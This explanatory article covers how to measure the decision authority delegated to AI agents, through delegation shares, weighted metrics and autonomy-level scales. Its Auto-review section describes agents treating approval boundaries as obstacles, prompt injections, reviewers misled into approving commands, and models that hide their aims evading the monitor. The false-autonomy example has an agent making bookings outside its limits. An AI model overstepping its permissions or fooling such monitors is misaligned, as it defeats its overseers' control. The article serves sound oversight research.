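# Measuring how much decision authority is delegated to autonomous AI

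## What does it mean to delegate a decision to an AI, and why measure it?

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving it the power to decide without another party's prior agreement. This power is called *decision authority*. People and organisations now give some of it to *agents*, which are AI systems that use tools in a loop to pursue a goal, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. Measuring this delegation means tracking what share of agents' actions takes effect without a person approving them first, and whether that share grows.

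Take a programmer who asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent reads some files and proposes a command that would delete a folder of old build files and rebuild the program from scratch. The command can come to run in several ways:

- The programmer reads the command and allows it. This is *prior approval*: a person says yes to a specific action before it happens.
- The programmer wrote a rule last week that lets the agent delete anything inside that folder. Such a rule is a *standing permission*, and it covers a whole class of actions in advance.
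- The programmer has switched on *auto-approve*, a setting under which the agent's actions run without a question about each one.
- A second AI system, an *automated reviewer*, checks the command in the programmer's place and lets it through.
- The agent works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off part of the computer, where it can delete its own copy of the folder without affecting anything outside.

In each of these cases a person made a decision, but they knew very different things when they made it. Someone who gives prior approval can see the command. Someone who writes a standing permission knows only the type of command, and someone who turns on auto-approve has agreed to commands that nobody could list. Someone who uses a sandbox has mostly decided how much damage is possible. As of February 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, required users by default to approve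 each action by hand, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Somebody therefore had to choose any other arrangement.

The unit of counting matters as much as the route. An *action* is one use of a tool by an agent, or tool call. A *turn* is the agent's work from one human message until the agent stops or someone stops it, and a *session* is a series of turns on one piece of work. Suppose the programmer's session has 40 actions, and the programmer approves 4 and lets the other 36 go ahead under standing permissions. The *delegation share*, the fraction that took effect without prior human approval, is 90%. The agent then bundles its edits into a *pull request*, a proposed change to shared code, and a colleague reads it before merging it into that code. Counted by code changes instead of actions, the same session's delegation share is zero, so anyone who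 quotes a share has to state the unit.

### Capability, adoption and authority

Discussions of AI agents often conflate three quantities. *Capability* is what a system can do. *Adoption* is how many people use it, how often, and for what. *Authority* is what the system is allowed to decide on its own.

Capability, adoption and authority can each rise without the other two. For example, a team of ten programmers uses an agent that has to ask before running each command. In March the vendor switches to a better model, and the agent starts fixing bugs it couldn't fix before. The same ten people still approve each command, so only capability has risen. In June the company gives the agent to ninety more programmers with the same settings. Adoption is now ten times higher, but people still approve every command. In September a manager changes one line in a settings file so that commands run without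 approval. This increases the agent's authority without changing the model or the number of users.

Published figures usually cover only one of the three. In a 2026 analysis of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a large site for sharing code, had more than doubled since late 2025. It also reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. Both figures measure adoption, so a programmer who approves every command for 20 hours would count the same as one who lets them all run without approval.

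Capability tests also fail to measure authority because they show what a model can do when nobody interrupts it and nothing is at stake. Anthropic compared such tests with its own usage records and described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of its evidence is that the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code lengthened smoothly through late 2025. If capability alone had driven the growth, it should have jumped with each new model. The size of the overhang is harder to estimate because the tests measure how long a task would take a person, while the usage records show how long the agent ran. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable.

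How much authority an AI has depends largely on its settings and the program that runs the model, rather than on the model itself. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore scores an agent's autonomy by inspecting that program's code, without giving the agent a task.

### The normal-technology thesis

Two broad expectations about AI differ on how much authority people will hand over to it. In April 2025, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study AI agents at Princeton University, set out the more conservative one in *AI as Normal Technology*. They group AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

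In their four-stage account, researchers improve the underlying methods, companies turn the methods into products, early users try the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt to what the products make possible. Narayanan's slides on the essay list what slows each stage, including learning curves, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms in the later ones. Electricity is the model case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, recalls that factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The gains came from changing the layout of the whole factory, which took 40 years.

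An agent's reliability limits how much authority people can delegate to it. If an agent with 70% accuracy solves the same 70% of tasks every time, a firm can leave those tasks to it. If it instead fails unpredictably on any task three times in ten, somebody has to watch them all. Narayanan's team measured models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it can be general-purpose, work where the stakes are high, or run without people.

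Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect that, as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. Narayanan later compared this role to that of a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that firms will always be tempted to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, but argue that doing so makes the work harder to follow and correct, and that the resulting risks will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect market forces to be the main reason firms keep control, with regulation in support, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

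Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to stop approving each action. In their view, approving every step loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the human approves actions without properly reviewing them or a less careful competitor wins. They favor methods between approving everything and trusting the model: audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, access limited to what the task needs, and rules for passing uncertain cases to a person. A high delegation share, measured by actions, is compatible with all of these controls. It would count against the thesis if AI systems gained authority over consequential matters without such controls.

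### Why authority is a test of the thesis

The thesis predicts that AI will spread slowly and that people will stay in control as it spreads, but either prediction could hold without the other. Adoption figures help test the first but provide little evidence about the second. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) makes a similar point about medicine. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors use AI, but the uses include transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. In both uses the doctor still decides. Conversely, a technology could spread to only a few firms, and those firms could let it make nearly all their decisions.

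Even in the thesis's own framework, no measurement directly records which decisions an AI system may make alone. Narayanan's slides pair each of the four stages with a type of measurement: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies (which measure how much a tool improves people's work) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation.

The factors that slow the adoption of AI may also have less effect on how quickly people give it authority. Rebuilding a factory takes capital, training and years, but a company that already uses an AI agent can sometimes widen the agent's authority by changing one setting. The guide acknowledges that new AI capabilities now reach users instantly, whereas earlier technologies arrived gradually and gave people time to learn, but it maintains that habits and organisations still change slowly. Counting changes to permission settings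 would show whether people adjust them as quickly as software changes or as slowly as organisations do.

Kapoor and Narayanan offer the thesis as both a prediction and a prescription. They want people to keep control and argue for policies that would help. Evidence that firms were giving control away would count against the prediction but could make the prescription more urgent. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of imminent superintelligence, sees such self-improvement as the central disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan do not, because they think AI's power is limited mostly by factors outside the technology, which better design cannot remove.

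Other critics accept slow diffusion and still reject the conclusion. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that institutions may absorb AI gradually but argues that this is a fact about institutions and doesn't settle what kind of technology AI is. Its author expects AI to decide what needs doing "potentially with little to no human input", and has "little doubt" that major businesses already discuss decisions with AI and possibly defer to it. The support for that last claim is thin, since it consists of several business briefs the author has seen that AI wrote in full. Using a brief written by AI is adoption, and it becomes delegation only if the executive stops weighing what the brief says.

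The essay's better argument comes from chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a machine, and for years argued that such teams beat the strongest machine alone. According to the essay, the human partner became useless around 2013. If the same happened in business or medicine, a person who kept the final say would only make results worse, and competition would push that person out. Kapoor and Narayanan had anticipated the chess example. They agree that a human in a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but argue that chess rewards fast calculation in a way that few real tasks do. The essay's counterexamples are predicting the shapes of proteins and proving theorems, where speed was not the obstacle and AI has gone well past what people managed.

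These examples weaken the claim that human performance is near its ceiling in most fields, but they are weaker evidence about delegating authority. Losing a chess game has no legal consequences, and a proof is easy to check afterwards. An organisation keeps a person in charge of a loan or a prescription partly because somebody has to answer for it, and that reason applies even if the person adds nothing to accuracy. It is unclear how long that reason would hold under competition, and the two sides have mostly argued about it by analogy.

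Another objection concerns the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Industrial Revolution mostly mechanised manual and highly repetitive work. On its reading, Narayanan allows that AI could take over most of the decision-making of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. That would be a shift in decision authority, which looks like a different kind of change.

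### What institutional caution means

People have long delegated decisions to machines. Autopilots hold an aircraft's course for hours, credit-scoring systems turn down loan applications that no officer has read, and trading programs place orders faster than anyone could approve them. The share of individual decisions delegated to such systems can come close to 100%, so a high share is not abnormal in itself. These systems do narrow jobs, and institutions have ways of testing them and assigning blame when they fail.

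*Institutional caution* is the usual practice of widening a new system's authority only in steps and after evidence, with someone liable and a way to withdraw the authority. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that organisations generally behave in roughly this way, requiring a system to prove reliable in less critical settings long before it gets access to consequential decisions. To judge a particular handover by this standard, an observer needs specific conditions to look for.

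| Condition | What an observer should find | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence first | A record of the system's performance on this kind of decision at lower stakes, older than the new authority | Authority widens on the strength of a benchmark or a product launch |
| Steps | Stages in a stated order, with a requirement for entering each | One switch covers trivial and grave actions alike |
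| Liability | An identifiable person or firm that pays, or loses a licence, when the system errs | Nobody can trace the harm to a decision, or the cost falls on outsiders |
| Reversibility | A way to undo the action and a way to withdraw the authority | The staff who could take the work back have gone |

For the team with the coding agent, caution might mean spending a month letting the agent read files without asking permission, then letting it edit them, and allowing deletions only after the team has found few bad proposals in the records and checked that the backups work. An agent that performs thousands of actions a day builds up a track record faster than a new employee, so the team could hand over authority quickly and still meet all four conditions. Going slowly doesn't guarantee that they are met. The trends that would count against the thesis are those in which AI is given authority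 before the conditions are met.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast self-driving cars with social media. They credit Waymo with a strong safety culture and the best safety record among self-driving car companies, and note that its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. In social media, companies let recommendation algorithms choose what people see, competitors copied one another, and regulators were slow to act. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that a crash is easy to trace to a car and its maker, while researchers still dispute what harm the feeds have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

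## What counts as one autonomous action?

A delegation share depends on the unit, the denominator, and which checks count as a person's approval. These choices can change the result more than the agents' behaviour does. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that 73% had a human involved in some way. In an illustrative log published by OpenAI, 0.03% of actions waited for a person. The two companies looked at different agents and also counted different things. Anthropic had its model Claude look for any sign of human involvement around each call, and it treats the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. OpenAI counted only the times an agent stopped to wait for an answer.

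### Units and denominators

Actions are the easiest unit to count, because the software that runs an agent can log each tool call, but they are very unequal. An agent that edits a file 300 times adds 300 times as many actions to the count as one that emails a customer once, so a sample of tool calls over-represents long workflows such as coding. Anthropic acknowledges this bias in its sample. It has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions.

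Agents that start other agents complicate the count further. The number of actions grows with the number of agents, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. If a programmer approves the one action that starts a helper agent, whoever is counting has to decide whether the helper's next 200 actions were approved or delegated.

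A decision is closer to what most people mean by authority, but it is harder to tell where one decision ends and another begins. Suppose an agent screens 200 suppliers and shows a manager the best three, and the manager picks one. The manager made the decision if the whole process counts as one, but if each supplier counts separately, the agent made 197 of the 200 decisions by rejecting those suppliers. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) treats an agent's influence over the options as a risk in its own right, even when a human makes the final choice. Payments raise a similar problem, since an agent could make 99% of a firm's payments but spend only 5% of its money.

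The denominator matters because agents spend many actions reading and searching, which few people would want to approve one at a time. Leaving these in pushes the delegation share up, and leaving them out requires a rule for which actions are consequential. Researchers have made different choices under the same name. Take a session in which an agent performs 40 actions and makes eight consequential decisions. A person has to approve four of the decisions, and later rolls back one other action. Three recent papers would give this session three different "human intervention rates":

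- *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI systems for chemistry, divides mandatory human checks by consequential decisions, which gives 4 out of 8, or 50%.
- *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and agents working together, takes the human steps as a share of all steps, which gives 5 out of 45, or 11%.
- *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, uses the frequency with which a supervisor has to approve, roll back or otherwise correct something. Per agent action, that is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%.

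### Which checks count as approval

It is sometimes unclear whether a person approved an action. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's staff use Codex, its coding agent. When Codex asks for permission, a user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Either choice takes one click, but the second might permit hundreds of later actions. Administrators also write rules that allow common harmless commands without approval, and Codex can do routine work in its sandbox without asking.

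OpenAI also reviews some actions afterwards. When a security alert flags something unusual, an AI system reads the Codex logs and passes its analysis to the security team. This review can limit damage and lead to better rules, but it does not count as prior approval. The same logs record each approval decision, so a company that keeps them could calculate its own delegation share.

Codex has one setting for when the agent must ask for approval and another for who answers, according to OpenAI's documentation. By default, the user answers. Changing who answers doesn't change the number of requests, but it can remove nearly all the human approvals.

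### How Auto-review works

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a change in how actions by OpenAI's Codex are approved. Until April 2026, Codex users could either answer frequent requests for approval or give the agent full access with no sandbox. Auto-review is a third option, in which an automated reviewer answers these requests in the user's place.

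Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit them within a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask before taking certain actions outside the sandbox, such as editing files elsewhere, reaching a blocked network address or opening a new website. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second agent, the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer gets the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does.

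The reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. It should deny requests that would leak secrets, destroy data or weaken security, but it can approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. Trębacz and colleagues use a separate agent as the reviewer because OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval boundaries as obstacles.

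After a denial, the main agent receives the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the turn. The user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't allow an override.

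Auto-review moves decisions on individual requests from a person to an AI system but leaves the sandbox and network limits unchanged, which is why OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". People still control the policy, since companies can rewrite part of it and users can set their own unless their company has done so. Anthropic has since made a similar automated check the default on several Claude Code plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

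### One log, several delegation shares

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and asked to take the other 720 outside it. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have waited for a person, which is 7.2% of actions. Under Auto-review three did, or 0.03%. The delegation share, however, depends on the definition:

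| Reviewer | What counts as human approval | Denominator | Actions that took effect without it | Delegation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A yes to the specific action | All 10,000 actions | 9,280 | 92.8% |
| Auto-review | A yes to the specific action | All 10,000 actions | 9,993 | 99.93% |
| Auto-review | A yes to the specific action | The 720 requests | 713 | 99.0% |
| Auto-review | The above, or a sandbox that a person set up | All 10,000 actions | 713 | 7.13% |
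| Auto-review | The above, or a reviewer that a person switched on | All 10,000 actions | 0 | 0% |

The strict definition, which counts an action as autonomous unless a person approved that specific action, is the most useful for tracking authority. Under looser definitions, a company could replace all its human reviewers with software and report no change in the share of autonomous actions. But the strict definition also makes an agent confined to a sandbox look as free as one with access to everything, so the share should be reported with a description of the sandbox.

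Counting actions also makes the switch to Auto-review look small, since the share rises only from 92.8% to 99.93%. Suppose the 10,000 actions came from 100 turns, with the requests spread evenly. Each turn would contain about seven requests under manual approval, so none would finish without a person, whereas at least 97 would under Auto-review. For a programmer who wants to leave an agent working overnight, the number of turns that finish without a person is the more relevant measure.

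The share can also change when the agent does the same work. OpenAI advises users who get too many mundane requests to widen the sandbox a little, for instance by adding a neighbouring project folder. If that folder accounted for 300 of the 720 requests, the share under manual approval would rise to 95.8%. Broad standing permissions also raise the share, but with much more risk. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

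### How reliable the reviewer is

These shares don't measure whether the reviewer was right. Trębacz and colleagues tested safety partly on synthetic cases, because OpenAI's own traffic contains few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The reviewer denied 99.3% of actions caused by injections that aimed to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data. The figure was 90.2% when attacks that delete or tamper with data were included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. In a harder monitoring test, the reviewer caught at least one action in 96.1% of cases.

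If ten of the 720 requests had resembled the overeager test cases, the reviewer would have approved about one of them, and it would appear in the log as one of the 713 approvals. The approval rate therefore can't show how many approvals were mistakes.

Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios in the log depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings. They also report that people and automated systems trying to break Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and that OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of system to offer firm guarantees. Nor is it a defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims, they add, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions and where 93% of the logged actions took place.

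The test scores may also be out of date. In April the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI deprecated this model from 31 August for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT login. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks, so a newer reviewer could well score higher.

### Weighting actions by consequence

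An unweighted share treats reading a file and wiring money as equal. A weighted share can correct for this:

D = Σ w(1 − h) / Σ w

Here *w* is an action's weight, meaning how much it matters, and *h* is 1 if a person approved the action beforehand and 0 otherwise. Suppose a log contains 990 trivial actions of weight 1 that nobody approved beforehand, and 10 serious actions of weight 100 that a person did approve. The unweighted delegation share is 99%, but the weighted share is 990 divided by 1,990, or about 50%.

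If the firm then stops requiring human approval for five of the ten serious actions, the unweighted share rises only to 99.5%, while the weighted share jumps to about 75%. In joint guidance, cybersecurity agencies ask organisations to keep human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. A weighted share would help show whether organisations are following that guidance.

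The formula keeps an action's consequence separate from its approval because approving an action doesn't change its consequence. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A wire transfer therefore has the same weight whether or not somebody has approved it.

Researchers broadly agree on what should make an action weigh more. *AURA-Eval* (2026) separates the severity of the harm from its scale and reversibility, so leaking a password to a thousand people is as severe as leaking it to one, but larger in scale. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for how far to automate an action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating new agents. It rates merging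 code as semi-reversible and releasing a payment as irreversible.

The formula requires a number for how many file reads equal one payment, which an ordering doesn't provide. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) gives weights from 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data to 5 for one that makes irreversible changes, such as executing trades. (This is Advaith Narayanan, not the co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*.) The weights are meant to score the tools an agent has rather than its actions, but applying the same ten-to-one ratio to actions would change the invented log's 50% to 91%. A thousand-to-one ratio would change it to 9%.

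The result therefore depends heavily on who chooses the weights. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the head of the business line to score an agent's potential impact and the chief risk officer to countersign. Both are accountable, but they work for the firm being measured, which could make itself look cautious by giving high weights to whatever its staff still approve. Anthropic instead had Claude rate the risk of its sampled tool calls from 1 to 10, and treats the ratings as comparisons rather than precise measurements. If these ratings were used as weights, no action could count more than ten times as much as another. An outside body could make gaming harder by fixing the weights before firms report, and firms could publish the share under several weight ratios.

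Even well-chosen weights can mislead when there are many trivial actions. If the agent in the invented log read twice as many files, its weighted share would rise from 50% to 66%, although it had gained no authority over anything serious. Narayanan and Nagaraj had the same problem with an agent that had 60 read-only tools. Simple addition ranked it near the most dangerous systems, so they capped the total that tools could contribute. Weighting each action separately also misses dangerous combinations. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it, and together they do something none could do alone.

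### Human effort and unauthorised actions

A delegation share also omits how much work people still do. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measure this with *human-in-the-loop load*, the total number of human interventions on the tasks an agent completes. Dividing it by the number of completed tasks gives the average per completed task. They also report the share of all tasks that an agent completes with at most a given number of interventions.

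The agent Prudentia tracks whether its data come from a trusted source. If only trusted data have influenced a consequential action, the agent can proceed, because no attacker could have planted the instruction. Otherwise it generally has to ask for approval. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, a basic agent that asked before each consequential action needed about 48 interventions in total and finished 24.3% of tasks without any. Adding data tracking cut the interventions to about 32 with no loss in completed tasks. Prudentia, which also plans its work to avoid having to ask, finished 59.1% of tasks without any intervention.

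No people took part in these tests, so Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed a person would have approved them. The load covers only completed tasks, so an agent can also lower it by failing more often. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, an earlier design, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). The tracking protects against planted instructions but not against the model's own mistakes, so it can't replace approvals meant to catch errors.

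Prudentia can also prompt a user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten, which reduces the number of interventions from ten to one. Under the strict definition, though, the delegation share for those ten actions rises from zero to 100%, because the user approved only the email.

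Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose counting people's time instead. Their *ratification burden* is the number of seconds people spend per authorised action, including time spent approving the rules that agents work under. If each request in OpenAI's log took a person ten seconds, the 720 requests would take two hours, or 0.72 seconds per action. The three requests that reached a user under Auto-review would take half a minute. An hour spent checking the reviewer's policy would add 0.36 seconds per action, and less if the agent took more actions under the same policy. A low burden could mean that the rules are good or that people approve requests without reading them.

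Armesto and Kolb's *false-autonomy rate* measures a different failure. It is the fraction of unauthorised actions that an agent carries out without first asking a person. In an example adapted from theirs, a travel agent may reserve a new domestic flight in the same cabin if it costs at most $200 more, and must ask about anything else. Suppose it handles 1,000 bookings, of which 20 fall outside those limits, and it asks about 15 of the 20 but reserves the other 5 anyway. Its false-autonomy rate is 25%, and its delegation share is 98.5%. An agent that asked about all 20 would have a false-autonomy rate of zero and a delegation share of 98%. The shares differ by only half a point because the delegation share counts the 5 unauthorised bookings in the same way as the authorised ones.

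An agent could bring its false-autonomy rate to zero by asking permission for every action, so Armesto and Kolb pair it with a rate of unnecessary requests. Their paper proposes these measures but doesn't test them. Auto-review's test on overeager actions comes close to measuring a false-autonomy rate, and its reviewer let through 9.7% of those actions. The researchers knew which actions were overeager because they had built the cases. A company measuring its own agents would first have to find the unauthorised actions, including those that no person or reviewer had noticed.

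## What do scales of autonomy levels measure?

A scale of autonomy levels describes how a machine and its user should divide the work. Engineers have used such scales since the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted them to AI agents. A level is easier to establish than a delegation share, because an observer can often work it out from a product's manual or code, without logs. But people may make many decisions when using one agent and almost none when using another at the same level.

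### Levels for machines

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people operate undersea vehicles from a distance. Their scale, in its widely cited form, has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
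5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

From level 6 up, the computer no longer needs the person's approval before it acts. Levels 2 to 4 differ instead in how far the computer narrows the person's options, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person learns after the computer has acted.

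*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. It rates four functions separately, each from fully manual to fully automatic: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The supplier-screening agent is highly automated in gathering and analysis, but leaves the final choice and the contract to the manager. A program that reorders paper whenever stock falls below 50 boxes does almost no analysis but places the order by itself. A single overall rating could put both systems in the middle of the scale, even though they automate different functions.

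The best-known levels are for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering association first issued in 2014, divides the driving as follows:

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system can't continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
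| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, who must stay ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System, for example by pulling over | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could manage |

A higher level doesn't imply better technology. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather performs a much harder task. SAE International therefore calls its levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are names and don't rank systems by merit or sophistication.

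### Levels for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads; the agent helps on demand | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
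| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide up a shared plan | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice and preferences | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | The user approves or rejects |
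| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | The user can read logs and switch the agent off |

They illustrate every level with the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. At L1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research, and at L5 it delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. The example supports their main claim, that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of things an agent can do, so an agent that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

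The "user" in this scale can be another AI system. A helper agent that constantly checks its work with the agent that started it would be at L2, even if no person saw any of it. In systems with several agents, a low level therefore doesn't show that people are involved.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels to agents. Their "principal" is usually the person or group directing the system:

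- **A.0:** The system acts only as its principal dictates.
- **A.1:** It can do a single task by itself, and the principal directly oversees the rest.
- **A.2:** It can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay ready to take control.
- **A.3:** It can do most tasks independently, but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- **A.4:** It can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, with the principal overseeing it outside them.
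- **A.5:** It can do all tasks without oversight.

Autonomy is one of four dimensions Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to describe AI agents. The others are efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and generality. Efficacy runs from E.0 to E.5 and combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. An agent with complete control of a simulation scores E.3, the same as one with limited control over physical objects. Because efficacy is separate, an agent can be described as fully autonomous but able to do little harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable without strict limits on efficacy.

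Their categories fit software agents less well. They call an environment "mediated" if the agent affects the real world only through people, and "physical" if it handles objects directly. A trading agent does neither, although the paper uses automated trading to show why efficacy matters.

Programmers have their own scales, such as the one in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026). At Level 0, an agent only makes suggestions. At Level 1 it asks before doing anything consequential, at Level 2 it completes a bounded task, and at Level 3 it works until it meets a measurable goal. At Level 4 several agents work in parallel, and at Level 5 a manager agent assigns the work and calls a person only for exceptions. Osmani points out that such a scale combines how far one agent may go with how many agents someone can coordinate, and proposes measuring the two separately. Ten agents that each ask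 before every edit would rate high on coordination but low on individual autonomy.

These scales broadly define autonomy as acting without outside direction, but they differ on whether it is an ability or a permission. *Defining AI Agents*, the September 2026 compendium, treats it as an ability, as do Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whereas Feng and colleagues treat it as part of a product's design. The compendium lists autonomy as one of five dimensions. Unlike Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four, these include learning and consistency over time but leave out generality.

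Even the word "agent" has no standard definition. The compendium quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which requires independence. Anthropic's definition requires only that the model direct its own process and use of tools, so it more easily covers an agent that must seek approval for each step. A report that agents have become "more autonomous" could therefore mean that they can do more alone, that people let them do more alone, or that the author has changed what counts as an agent.

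### One product at several levels

OpenAI's Codex shows how a setting can change an agent's level. On a plain reading of the two scales, three of its configurations come out as follows:

| Codex configuration | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user before acting outside the sandbox | L4 | A.3 |
| Asks the automated reviewer instead | L4 | A.4 |
| Has full access and never asks | Close to L5 | A.5 |

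Switching to the automated reviewer raises Codex by one level on the second scale but leaves it at L4 on the first, because the user still hears about some of the actions the reviewer blocks. Yet in OpenAI's log, the same switch removed nearly all human approvals. Even with full access, Codex falls short of L5 on a strict reading, because the user can type a new instruction at any time, whereas an L5 user can only shut the agent down.

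A coding agent that has to ask before every action is harder to assign to a level. Feng and colleagues say that such a rule gives even a capable agent low autonomy, but the agent may have planned the whole job itself, which is typical of L3 or L4. Rating planning and acting separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues do, would avoid the problem.

The company that hosts an agent can also change its level. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing platform that offers Codex, Claude Code and other coding agents as third-party tools and adds its own approval controls for actions that change something. "Codex is an L4 agent" is therefore an incomplete description, like a delegation share without its unit. SAE International deals with the same problem in cars by assigning levels to features instead of vehicles, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control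 and Level 4 parking.

### Scoring autonomy from code

Because settings matter so much, one way to find an agent's autonomy level is to read its settings. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* does this for programs built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, by rating five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and how much its environment restricts it. The other three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed pattern, whether the agent consults a person, and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

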